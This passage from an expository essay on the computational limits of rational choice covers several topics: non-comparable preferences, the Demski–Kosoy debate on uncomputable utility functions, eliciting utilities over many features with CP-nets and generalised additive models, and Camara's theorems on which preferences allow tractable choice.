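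Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy suitably adapted axioms but have no expected-utility representation, because at some stages no two lotteries are comparable. The same difficulty arises for the commuter if her only options are the train and the bus, and she is waiting for a message that will tell her whether the trains are running or delayed. She prefers the train if they are running and the bus if they are delayed. Before the message arrives, she can confirm only what will be true in both cases, so she can't compare any two different lotteries over the train and the bus.

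Even at this stage, a utility function would have to give the train a real number that she could approximate to any precision. Those approximations would have to remain correct after either message, so the train's utility would be the same in both cases, and so would the bus's. But their order has to reverse from one case to the other, so no utility function can represent her preferences at all three stages.

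Prasad excludes such cases by assuming minimal comparability, which requires that around every stage there is some range over which the agent either prefers one particular lottery to another or is indifferent between all lotteries. The commuter fails this condition before the message arrives. If she met it along with the other axioms, she would either have two reference lotteries for calibrating her utilities or need only a constant utility function. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the stages are the real numbers, and at stage x the train has utility x and the bus has utility 0, a continuous utility function exists even though the agent can't compare the train and the bus around x = 0.

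Different stages may require different pairs of reference lotteries, which can produce several local utility functions instead of a global one. If the local functions agree wherever their ranges overlap, they combine into one function. But functions based on different reference lotteries may use different scales and disagree there. Prasad therefore needs a slightly stronger version of minimal comparability to guarantee a global function.

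If the rankings of fixed lotteries never change between stages, the utility of each prize is also constant, and new information affects expected utility only by changing the probabilities. A version of the classical theorem also holds if every statement is either confirmed or ruled out at each stage. This assumption eliminates non-comparability, but it also removes the limit on the agent's knowledge that the theory was meant to describe.

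### The button that nobody has to push today

Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent doesn't need a computable utility function over complete worlds. He opposes the view that each world is a full physical description whose utility an algorithm must be able to calculate. On that view, if an agent cares about beauty and a world consists of particles, the algorithm must identify beauty from a description of the particles.

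His main example is a button that an agent may push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pushing it is worth −10. A string of digits describes each world, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. If the string contains a 1, an algorithm that reads the digits in order will eventually find it and return 10. If every digit is 0, the algorithm can't return −10 after reading any finite number of them, because a later digit might be a 1. The utility function is discontinuous at the string of zeros, so it isn't computable.

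Demski suggests evaluating events instead of worlds, as Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker did. An event, such as "the agent pushes the button this week", can leave most of the world undescribed, and there need not be any complete descriptions at all. The values have to be consistent when an event splits into parts. If A and B can't both happen, then

value of (A or B) = (P(A) × value of A + P(B) × value of B) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

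where P(A) and P(B) are their probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never push the button, a 1/4 chance that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. At the start, the expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the chance of never pushing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days, these numbers are 4/5 and −6. The agent can calculate each of them without examining an infinite string. It can also see that pushing the button now is worth 10, so it pushes it at once.

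Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Demski's post, doubts that an agent can usually calculate expected utility when the utility function is uncomputable. In her counterexample, coin flips determine a program, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite history by running programs for as many steps as the history has days. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, Ω, the uncomputable probability that a random program stops. If the utility is 10 when the button is pushed and −10 when it never is, the expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable.

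Kosoy's example shows that computable beliefs about every finite period are not enough. Demski's calculation worked because the agent started with a computable probability of never pushing the button. In Kosoy's case, if only finite sums had to be consistent, an agent could assign "the button is eventually pushed" any computable probability from Ω to 1. An agent that chose 1 would remain certain of an eventual push, however many days passed without one. If infinite sums must also be consistent, the probability has to be Ω, which is not computable.

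Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of updating beliefs so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. He accepts that such an agent might put off a task forever while still believing it will eventually do it. Kosoy isn't convinced that logical induction solves the problem, and she questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. For instance, the utility could be −10 unless someone pushes the button within a million days. An algorithm can compute this function by reading a million digits, although the function gives no credit for a push on the following day.

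She agrees with Demski that physical descriptions of the world are a poor basis for preferences, since the agent would have to redefine its utility function whenever its theory of physics changed. But she argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the events or how the agent should update the values of those events. Her proposed solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps utility functions but changes how the agent calculates expectations. She acknowledges that it has drawbacks.

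An agent can sometimes choose without computing expected utilities, though both sides focus on computing them. Suppose it can push the button itself or leave it to Kosoy's random program. Pushing it is worth 10, and leaving it to the program is worth 20Ω − 10, which is less than 10 because some programs never stop. The agent can therefore tell that it should push the button without calculating Ω.

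Other choices are harder. If the alternative to the program is a sure reward worth 3, leaving the button to the program is better when Ω is above 0.65. The agent can confirm this by running programs until the total probability of those that have stopped passes 0.65. If Ω is lower, the total never reaches 0.65. The agent might find another way to prove that, but no algorithm can determine which option is better for every possible sure reward, because such an algorithm could be used to compute Ω.

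## Building a utility function over many features

Even when a utility function is computable, building it over many features can take a huge number of comparisons. For example, ranking every combination of twenty yes-or-no features takes almost 20 million. The agent has much less work to do if the features contribute to utility separately or in small groups, because it can then measure each contribution and add them up.

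### How much structure saves

Suppose the commuter is looking for a flat and cares about twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is quiet, whether it is near the station and whether it has a balcony. The number of entries she has to store depends on how the features interact.

| Form of the utility function | What she stores | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A utility for every outcome | 1,048,576 |
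| Chain of overlapping pairs: u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃) + … + u₁₉(x₁₉, x₂₀) | Four combinations for each of 19 pairs | 76 |
| Additively separable: u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₂₀(x₂₀) | What a "yes" adds for each feature | 20 |

Each of the twenty terms in the additively separable function needs only one number, because a "no" can count as zero. This function can't express that a balcony is worth more on a quiet street, but the chain can if the two features are adjacent in it.

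Interactions among small groups of features need few entries. With twenty yes-or-no features, terms for every possible pair would take 190 × 4 = 760 entries in total. Large groups need far more, because a term for k features has 2ᵏ entries. If all twenty features interact in one term, that term is the full table again.

### Independence conditions

Whether the commuter can use a shorter form depends on her preferences. A group of features X is preferentially independent of the remaining features Y if her ranking of X's values, with Y held fixed, is the same wherever she fixes Y:

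(x, y) ≿ (x′, y) if and only if (x, y′) ≿ (x′, y′)

for all values x and x′ of X and all values y and y′ of Y. This is the definition in *CP-nets* by Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004). It allows her to rank the values of X once and use that ranking everywhere. It doesn't settle trade-offs. If she prefers quiet to noise and a balcony to none, she still has to choose between a quiet flat without a balcony and a noisy flat with one.

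Even if every feature is preferentially independent of the rest, the agent's preferences may not fit an additively separable utility function. Someone choosing a flat might always want quiet, a nearby station and a balcony, but care more about quiet than the station if the flat has no balcony, and more about the station if it has one. An additively separable function can't represent these preferences, because the gain from quiet would have to be both larger and smaller than the gain from the station.

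Utility independence is preferential independence applied to lotteries. Suppose she ranks the train above the bus and the bus above walking in all weathers. In sunshine, she finds the bus as good as a 70% chance of the train and a 30% chance of walking, but in rain the chance of the train must be 90%. Her mode of travel is then preferentially independent of the weather but not utility independent of it. If the chance were 70% in both cases, she could measure the utility of the bus once without specifying the weather. For a single yes-or-no feature, the two conditions are equivalent, because a lottery over two values is fully described by the probability of getting the better one.

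Even utility independence doesn't guarantee that a utility function can be written as a sum of one term per feature. Suppose the bus's utility is always 70% of the way from that of walking to that of the train, but the train is worth three units more than walking in rain and only one unit more in sunshine. She then prefers an even chance of taking the train in rain or walking in sunshine to an even chance of walking in rain or taking the train in sunshine. Both lotteries give the same chance of the train and the same chance of rain, so an additively separable function would rate them equally.

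Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, define generalised additive independence for a list of groups of features, which may overlap. It requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination of values within each group. Peter Fishburn, who introduced the condition in 1967, proved that it holds if and only if the utility function is a sum with one term per group. The function is additively separable if each group is a single feature, and it is the chain if the groups are neighbouring pairs.

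### From "other things equal" statements to a graph

People often describe their preferences in general statements, such as "I'd rather have a balcony, other things being equal". In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie and Doyle (2002) turn a list of such statements into a utility function. (*Ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal".) One of their examples is a preference for programming tutors who got an A in software engineering. It ranks two tutors who differ only in that grade, but not two who also differ in whether they have graduated.

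The algorithm rewrites each statement as one or more rules about yes-or-no features. In a rule, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and ∗ means either, as long as the feature has the same value on both sides. With four features, the rule ∗∗01 ≻ ∗∗10 covers four specific preferences, including 0001 ≻ 0010 and 1101 ≻ 1110. It doesn't rank 0101 against 1010, because those outcomes also differ in their first two features.

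The basic version of the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a point for every outcome.
2. Draw an arrow from x to y whenever a rule ranks x above y.
3. If the arrows form a cycle, report that the statements contradict each other.
4. Otherwise, set the utility of each outcome to the number of arrows on the longest path that starts there.

If there is an arrow from x to y, the longest path from x is longer than the longest path from y, because a path from x can go to y and then follow y's longest path. So the better outcome gets the higher number. In a thesis of the same title, McGeachie (2002) also allows statements that one outcome is at least as good as another. A cycle made up only of these statements is consistent, and all the outcomes on it get the same utility.

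The statements usually leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but the utility function has to rank them anyway. Counting arrows gives the lowest utility to an outcome that no rule mentions. McGeachie and Doyle also describe a version that gives it the highest. Both versions fit the statements, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

With N features there are 2ᴺ outcomes, and a short list of rules can connect them all. McGeachie and Doyle give four rules that arrange all 16 combinations of four features in a single line:

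- ∗∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗∗0
- ∗∗10 ≻ ∗∗01
- ∗100 ≻ ∗011
- 1000 ≻ 0111

Twenty rules of this form produce a line of 1,048,576 outcomes, and the search for the longest path has to follow all of it. This method's worst-case running time is therefore exponential in the number of features. But the four rules in the example rank outcomes as binary numbers, so a sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 represents them immediately. The example therefore doesn't show that every method must take exponential time, and McGeachie and Doyle leave the complexity of the problem open.

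### Splitting the features into groups

McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, avoid the full graph by looking for groups of features that are independent of each other. They call this utility independence, but they define it for rankings without lotteries, so it is preferential independence in the sense above. Their algorithm starts with each feature in its own group. It merges groups when two rules show that a preference about one feature reverses when the value of another changes. It then builds a small graph for each group and looks for a weighted sum of the groups' utilities that satisfies all the rules.

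Suppose the commuter makes four statements about flats, with the features in the order quiet, near the station, balcony. If q, n and b are the weights for a "yes" on each feature, in that order, each statement puts a condition on them.

| Statement, other things being equal | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| I'd rather have quiet than a nearby station | 10∗ ≻ 01∗ | q > n |
| I'd rather have a nearby station than a balcony | ∗10 ≻ ∗01 | n > b |
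| I'd rather be near the station than far from it | ∗1∗ ≻ ∗0∗ | n > 0 |
| I'd rather have a balcony than none | ∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗0 | b > 0 |

No preference about one feature reverses when another feature changes, so the algorithm keeps three groups of one feature each. The rules are consistent together, but they conflict when the algorithm looks at one feature at a time. On distance to the station alone, 10∗ ≻ 01∗ favours a flat far away, while ∗1∗ ≻ ∗0∗ favours one nearby.

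To resolve such a conflict, the algorithm lets a group's utility function violate some of the rules, as long as every rule agrees with the function of at least one group. The rule ∗1∗ ≻ ∗0∗ concerns only the station, so the station's function must agree with it and violate 10∗ ≻ 01∗. The function for quiet can still agree with 10∗ ≻ 01∗. With many groups there may be many ways to make these choices, so McGeachie and Doyle write the requirements as a logical formula and use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but solvers handle many large formulas quickly.

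The last step is to find weights that meet the conditions in the table. One solution is q = 3, n = 2 and b = 1:

| Flat | Utility |
|---|---|
| Quiet, near, balcony | 6 |
| Quiet, near | 5 |
| Quiet, balcony | 4 |
| Quiet only | 3 |
| Near, balcony | 3 |
| Near only | 2 |
| Balcony only | 1 |
| None of the three | 0 |

In this case, the longest paths in the full graph of eight outcomes give the same numbers. The four statements determine which flat is better in 27 of the 28 pairs, but not whether quiet alone is better than a nearby station and a balcony together. The weights above give these two flats equal utility, while weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the quiet flat a higher utility and weights of 4, 3 and 2 give it a lower one.

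Now suppose the trains are so loud that she'd rather not have a balcony near the station, though she still wants one elsewhere. The rules ∗10 ≻ ∗11 and ∗01 ≻ ∗00 replace ∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗0. Her preference about balconies now depends on the station, so the algorithm merges the two features into one group. The group's combinations, from best to worst, are near without a balcony (3), near with one (2), far with one (1) and far without (0). A nearby station adds three units if there is no balcony but only one if there is. Since she always prefers quiet to a nearby station, quiet must be worth more than three units. Weights of 4 for quiet and 1 for the group are enough.

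McGeachie and Doyle estimate that the whole method takes polynomial time if each group has about log₂ N features and there aren't too many conflicts. For example, if twenty features are split into five groups of four, the groups' graphs need only 5 × 16 = 80 points in total. But in pathological cases, the number of conflicts could grow as the factorial of the number of rules.

The number of inequalities for the weights can also become large, because the method requires one for every setting of the features that a rule leaves open in the groups it involves. A rule that mentions one feature in each of the five groups leaves 15 open, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 inequalities. Most are redundant. In the balcony example, the condition that quiet be worth more than three units made the condition for one unit unnecessary. Taking the least favourable case in each group gives a single inequality for each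 rule.

Sometimes no weights work, so the algorithm has to merge groups and try again. In the worst case, all the features end up in one group, and the algorithm is left with the full graph again.

### Storing conditional preferences in a CP-net

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores preferences like the one about balconies without turning them into numbers. For each feature, the agent names its "parents", which are the other features that affect her preference about it. A table then ranks the feature's values for every combination of the parents' values, other things being equal. One of the examples that Boutilier and colleagues give is an evening outfit:

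| Feature | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | None | Black over white |
| Trousers | None | Black over white |
| Shirt | Jacket and trousers | Red if they are the same colour, white if they differ |

The tables have six entries in all: one for the jacket, one for the trousers and four for the shirt. Twenty yes-or-no features with at most two parents each would need at most 80 entries.

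A CP-net is acyclic if no chain of parents leads from a feature back to itself. In an acyclic CP-net, the agent can find the best outcome in linear time, as *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes. It goes through the features, parents before children, and gives each one its best value given the values already chosen for its parents. Here the result is a black jacket, black trousers and a red shirt.

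This method finds the best outfit because the agent can turn any other outfit into the chosen one through improvements alone. The agent changes the other outfit's features to the chosen values in the same order. By the time it reaches a feature, that feature's parents already have their final values, so any change to it is an improvement. The method still works if some features are fixed in advance. For example, if only the white jacket is clean, the agent picks black trousers and then a white shirt.

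### Why comparing two outcomes can be harder

It may be much harder to tell whether a CP-net ranks one given outcome above another. A change to one feature is an improving flip if the feature's table ranks the new value above the old one, given the current values of the feature's parents. One outcome dominates another if a sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first.

The sequence can be very long, even between outcomes that look almost the same. Suppose an agent has three features and its only improving flips are the seven steps in this sequence, from worst to best:

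000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

The last outcome dominates the first and differs from it in only one feature, but showing this takes all seven flips. With twenty features, 39 fairly short conditional preferences can describe a similar path with 1,048,575 flips.

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that deciding dominance is PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. PSPACE includes all of NP, because an algorithm can check possible solutions one after another and reuse the same memory. A PSPACE-complete problem is therefore at least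 as hard as any problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe it is harder.

Dominance is in PSPACE because an algorithm can search for a sequence of improving flips without storing the whole sequence. It tries every outcome as a possible midpoint and tests each half in the same way, reusing the same memory, though this may take an enormous amount of time. To show that the problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, Goldsmith and colleagues reduce planning to it. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which changes some facts if certain conditions hold. The reduction turns states into outcomes and actions into improving flips, so a plan exists exactly when the goal dominates the start. The proof breaks actions that change several facts at once into single changes.

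This result covers nets with cycles, which even simple preferences can require. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Each feature is the other's parent. These preferences are consistent, but they have two outcomes that no flip can improve, and the net doesn't rank one above the other. Other cyclic nets are inconsistent. If someone wants her scarf to match her coat but her coat to differ from her scarf, improving flips cycle forever. Checking a net for inconsistency is also PSPACE-complete. McGeachie and Doyle avoid this problem by assuming the statements don't contradict each other.

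Acyclic nets are always consistent, but testing dominance is NP-hard even for them, apart from some special cases. An agent choosing between two options doesn't always need to test dominance, though. In an acyclic net with complete tables, it can check each feature after its parents until it finds one on which the options differ. The option with the better value there can't be dominated by the other, because improving flips could make that feature worse only after changing one of its ancestors, and the ancestors could then never all return to their original values. Choosing that option is therefore consistent with the net, even if the agent never learns whether the net ranks it higher.

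### Measuring utilities a few features at a time

A CP-net has no numbers, so an agent can't use it to make most choices between lotteries. Those choices require cardinal utilities, which are difficult to measure by comparing complete outcomes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, cite evidence that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six features. Most questions in their method, which they first presented in 2005, involve only small groups of features.

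Building a utility function over many features is straightforward if the function is additively separable. The agent can measure each feature on its own scale, from 0 for its worst value to 1 for its best, because the terms for the other features cancel when it compares outcomes that differ only in that feature. When terms share features, how good one term's features are "on their own" has no definite answer. Suppose u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃) represents the agent's preferences, and changing x₂ from yes to no lowers u₁ from 10 to 5. Subtracting 5 from u₁ and adding 5 to u₂ whenever x₂ is yes, and doing the reverse whenever it is no, leaves the total the same for every outcome. But the same change in x₂ now raises u₁ from 5 to 10.

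Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding a group's neighbours fixed. These are the features outside the group that share a term with a feature inside it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a default outcome, such as the commuter's current flat.
2. For each group, find the best and worst combinations of its values when all other features have their default values. The resulting complete outcomes are the group's anchors.
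3. With the neighbours at their default values, calibrate each other combination against lotteries between the group's best and worst combinations. This gives the group a local scale from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the anchors against the best and worst outcomes overall, to put the local scales on a common scale.

In the chain of twenty features, the group (x₅, x₆) has the neighbours x₄ and x₇. A local question about this group therefore involves only four features, with x₄ and x₇ held fixed. The other 16 appear only in terms that are the same for both options, so their values don't affect the answer.

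The agent then adds up the groups, taking care not to count shared features twice. With three features and the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), the formula is

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, d₃) + u(d₁, x₂, x₃) − u(d₁, x₂, d₃)

where d₁ and d₃ are default values. The last term removes the extra contribution from x₂.

### How many global measurements remain

For m groups, the method needs 2m measurements of complete outcomes, or only m if the default is the worst outcome, because every group's lower anchor is then the default itself. With the worst outcome as the default, the commuter's twenty features need the following numbers of measurements:

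| Form of the utility function | Local measurements | Global measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 1,048,574 |
| Chain of 19 pairs | 38 | 19 |
| Additively separable | 0 | 20 |

Each pair of yes-or-no features in the chain has four combinations of values, two of which are anchors, so the other two need local measurements. The additively separable function needs none because both values of each feature are anchors.

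If each measurement takes ten comparisons, the chain needs 380 local comparisons and 190 global ones. Suppose a local comparison takes five seconds and a global one takes an hour, as in the sandwich example. The chain's local comparisons then take about 32 minutes in total and its global ones take 190 hours, whereas the full table, which uses no structure, would take about 1,200 years.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach on a car-rental problem with 26 features and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. The utility function had 378 parameters and 13 groups of at most five features each, so it needed at most 26 global measurements. In the earlier study, they assumed the anchors' utilities were known and asked simulated customers yes-or-no questions about local lotteries. Choosing the most informative question each time cut the loss from a poor recommendation by at least half within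 50 questions, while choosing questions at random cut it by at most 20% after 100.

In the later study, Braziunas and Boutilier no longer assumed the anchors were known. They measured the most that a recommended car could fall short of the best one, given the answers so far. Several strategies, including some that asked only local questions, reduced this figure from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. But only strategies that also asked about anchors reduced it to zero. These results suggest that an agent can often choose well before it has put all its local scales on a common scale. Both studies used simulated answers without mistakes, so they don't show how well people would answer the questions.

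Braziunas and Boutilier consider questions about complete outcomes unavoidable, but those questions don't have to involve distant references. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the commuter only needs the ratios between the local scales. She can find them by comparing an improvement in one group with an improvement in another while keeping everything else at its default value.

In the chain, she can work out the ratios from her local measurements, much as she could link her scales for lunches and days out. Neighbouring pairs share a feature, so an outcome that differs from the default only in that feature appears on both scales. If it differs from the default by 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second, one unit on the second scale is worth two on the first. Eighteen such conversions link all 19 pairs without any global measurements. This works only if changing each shared feature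 affects her utility when the others have their default values. Errors again build up along the chain.

All these shortcuts depend on knowing which features are independent. The commuter would have to make 2¹⁹ = 524,288 comparisons to confirm by brute force that her preference for a balcony never depends on the other 19 features. Braziunas and Boutilier take the groups as given, and McGeachie and Doyle's algorithm treats features as independent unless a statement shows otherwise. If she forgets to mention that trains spoil the balcony, the algorithm assigns too much utility to balconies near the station, and measuring the weights more precisely won't correct the mistake. Even with the right groups and accurate utilities, she may find it hard to work out which available combination has the highest total.

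## Choosing the best option when the utility function is known

An agent that can instantly calculate the utility of any outcome still has to find the best option. If there are ten options, it can calculate all ten utilities and pick the highest. But a choice often consists of many smaller decisions, and the number of ways to combine them can be astronomical. Finding the best combination can then be intractable, even if every combination is allowed.

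### Many decisions at once

In Camara's model, the agent makes n decisions at the same time, and each decision has k options. Each option gives an amount of one feature, between 0 and 1, that depends on which of m chance events happens. The agent knows their probabilities and can combine the options freely.

*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier draft of the same work, gives the example of an insurance company that can accept or reject a contract from each of n clients. The chance events might be different levels of wildfire in the coming summer. If many of the contracts pay out in the same fires, the value of accepting one depends on which others the company accepts.

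With n clients, k options for each and m levels of wildfire, the company can describe the whole choice with about n × m × k numbers, which list what each option pays at each level. But it has kⁿ combinations to choose from. With 50 clients, two options for each and ten levels of wildfire, the list has 1,000 numbers and there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Calculating the expected utility of one combination takes about 500 steps, so a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 18 years to check them all.

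Camara calls an agent rational if its choices always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. The agent is tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can make every choice of the kind just described and every choice between two lotteries.

An agent with an additively separable utility function can meet both conditions. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can pick the best option for each decision without considering the others. This is the narrowest form of choice bracketing, with one decision in each bracket. The insurance company would need about 1,000 steps.

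### Why deciding separately can fail

Camara's example of what this can lose involves fruit. An agent can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, and it likes all kinds equally. Its utility is therefore the largest amount it gets of any one fruit:

u(x) = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

For each fruit, the agent can choose to receive one piece if a coin lands heads or one piece if it lands tails. With two fruits, it should bet on heads for one and tails for the other. It then always has something to eat, so its expected utility is 1. If it bets on the same side for both, it gets two pieces half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5.

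An agent that decides about each fruit separately can't see the difference. Betting on either side gives an even chance of one piece, so the agent may well bet on heads both times. If heads gave even slightly more, it would always do so.

With a single coin, the problem is easy for any number of fruits, because one bet on each side is enough. It becomes hard when there are many chance events and each option gives a reward in a different set of them.

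### From a logic problem to a choice of fruit

Camara shows this by a reduction from MAX 2-SAT. Given a list of clauses, each true if at least one of its two halves is true, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible are true. Michael Garey, David Johnson and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-hard, although it is easy to check whether all the clauses can be true together.

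Take three variables, a, b and c, and four clauses:

1. a, or b
2. not a, or c
3. not b, or not c
4. not a, or not c

The reduction turns these clauses into a choice of fruit as follows:

- Each variable becomes a fruit. Here a stands for apples, b for bananas and c for cherries.
- Each clause becomes an equally likely event. With four clauses, the events can be the rolls of a four-sided die.
- Each fruit has two options, "true" and "false". The "true" option gives one piece in every event whose clause contains the variable. The "false" option gives one piece in every event whose clause contains "not" and the variable.

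| Fruit | "True" pays on a roll of | "False" pays on a roll of |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| Bananas | 1 | 3 |
| Cherries | 2 | 3 or 4 |

The agent has something to eat after a roll exactly when its choices make the clause for that roll true. Its expected utility is therefore the share of the clauses that are true. If it chooses "false" for apples, "true" for bananas and "false" for cherries, it gets fruit on every roll and its expected utility is 1. Choosing "true" for all three gets it fruit only on a 1 or a 2, so its expected utility is 0.5. The other six combinations give 0.75.

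An agent that decided about each fruit separately would choose "false" for apples and for cherries, since those options give a reward on two rolls instead of one. It would be indifferent about bananas, and if it chose "false" there too, it would get nothing on a roll of 1.

Sometimes the clauses can't all be true at once. If we add "a, or not b" as a fifth clause and use a five-sided die, at most four clauses can be true together, so the best expected utility falls to 0.8. In every case, the agent's best combination also solves the logic problem.

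For n variables and m clauses, writing out the fruit options takes about 2nm steps, so an agent that could always find the best combination quickly could also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly. Given the utility function, the expected utility of any single combination is easy to calculate. The problem is hard because there are too many combinations to check and no known shortcut always works.

### Symmetric preferences

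The fruit function is symmetric, meaning that swapping the amounts of any two features leaves the utility unchanged. Camara's Theorem 1 shows that any rational and tractable agent with symmetric preferences must have an additively separable utility function. Camara's Lemma 4 shows that this function must also be easy to approximate, because the agent must be able to choose between any two lotteries.

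Theorem 1 assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture.

To prove the theorem, Camara needs a reduction for every symmetric function that isn't additively separable. Each such function has two amounts, r and s, for which

u(r, r, …) + u(s, s, …) ≠ u(r, s, …) + u(s, r, …)

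with the other features held fixed. If the left side is larger, Camara reduces MAX 2-SAT to the agent's choice. If it is smaller, the reduction starts from MIN 2-SAT, which asks for as few true clauses as possible and is also NP-hard.

These reductions need more care than the one for fruit. Suppose the utility is the square of the total, (x₁ + x₂ + …)². If the agent used the fruit options, a clause with one true half would give a utility of 1 and a clause with two true halves would give 4. The agent might then make both halves of some clauses true and leave other clauses false.

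Camara removes this distortion by splitting each clause's event into three equally likely parts and changing the payments. In the first part, an option pays about 0.816 (the square root of 2/3) if it makes either half of the clause true. In the second, it pays 1 if it makes the first half false or the second half true. In the third, it pays 1 if it makes the first half true or the second half false.

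| True halves | Utility in first third | Utility in second third | Utility in last third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| First only | 0.67 | 0 | 4 | 1.56 |
| Second only | 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A true clause now adds the same amount no matter what makes it true, so the agent again does best by making as many clauses true as possible.

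The theorem applies to an investor who cares only about total income. Her utility is f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is symmetric. For it to be additively separable, f(2r) + f(2s) must equal 2f(r + s) for all r and s, so f must be a straight line and the investor must be indifferent to risk. If she is even slightly risk-averse, no polynomial-time algorithm can always choose her best option, unless P = NP.

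### Preferences that treat decisions differently

Many preferences aren't symmetric. In another of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and what to buy, including petrol, snow boots and a hammock. The value of each purchase depends on the location, but not on the other purchases:

u(x) = u₂(x₁, x₂) + u₃(x₁, x₃) + u₄(x₁, x₄) + …

where x₁ is the location. This function isn't additively separable, but the choice is still easy. For each location, the person works out which purchases she would make if she lived there. She then compares the locations, taking those plans as given. With ten locations and twenty yes-or-no purchases, she makes 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 evaluations and then compares ten totals. Checking every combination would mean comparing more than ten million.

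Camara calls methods like this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through the decisions in some order and makes a plan for each. A plan may depend on a few decisions that are still open, and the agent follows it once it has settled those.

How well this works depends on which decisions interact. Camara represents each decision as a point in a network and joins two points with a line unless the utility function can be written as a sum of two terms, one that doesn't depend on the first decision and one that doesn't depend on the second. In the example, the only lines are those joining the location to each purchase.

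The Hadwiger number of a network measures how densely its points are connected. It is the largest number of points, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting points and merging joined ones. The number is 2 for the location network (Camara's paper prints 1, but its definition gives 2) and for the chain of overlapping pairs that the commuter could use for flats. If the preferences are symmetric but not additively separable, every decision interacts with every other, and the number is n.

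Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than log n. The limit comes from the time it takes to check combinations of options. Among 1,024 yes-or-no decisions, a group of ten that all interact has 1,024 combinations to check, while a group of twenty has over a million.

By Theorem 2, a rational and tractable agent must have a Hadwiger separable utility function, even if its preferences aren't symmetric. The agent can use "advice", which is information it prepares once for all menus with descriptions of the same length. The advice can be at most polynomially long. For example, it might list which decisions interact.

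Theorem 2 relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It says that no algorithm, even with a crib sheet, can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, such as 2^√n steps for n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses with three parts each can all be true at once. Camara needs the stronger conjecture because a Hadwiger number slightly above log n would let the agent solve 3-SAT in subexponential time but not necessarily in polynomial time, so assuming P ≠ NP would not be enough to rule it out.

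### A problem with the converse

Theorem 3 is the converse of Theorem 2. According to Camara, an agent can use dynamic choice bracketing and a crib sheet to find the best combination in polynomial time if its utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to calculate.

This claim is too strong as printed. The NP-hard problem of guarding a building is a counterexample. Each decision is whether to leave one junction unguarded. Each unguarded junction adds 1 to the utility, and each corridor without a guard at either end subtracts 3. Posting a guard at one end of such a corridor loses 1 but adds back at least 3, so the best choice covers every corridor with as few guards as possible.

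Two decisions interact only if a corridor connects their junctions. If the building has one floor and no corridors cross, the network can be drawn on a flat page. Merging connected junctions can't create crossings, and five points can't all be joined to each other on a page without lines crossing. The Hadwiger number is therefore at most 4, however large the building is. The guarding problem is still NP-hard for these buildings. A single utility function on an infinite triangular grid of junctions can represent all of them, because a menu can require a guard at any junction that a particular building doesn't need.

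Dynamic choice bracketing fails here because the plans depend on too many open decisions. As the agent works across a grid, its plans for the part behind it depend on a whole row of junctions in front, and the row gets longer as the grid grows. Computer scientists measure this dependence by treewidth, which is large for a grid even though the Hadwiger number is small. Camara notes that earlier algorithms required a small treewidth. Dynamic choice bracketing does run in polynomial time if treewidth grows no faster than log n and the number of options per decision is fixed.

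Theorem 2 doesn't depend on its converse. Hadwiger separability is still necessary for a rational agent's choices to be tractable, but not sufficient. Camara's website lists the working paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Approximate choices and the expected utility axioms

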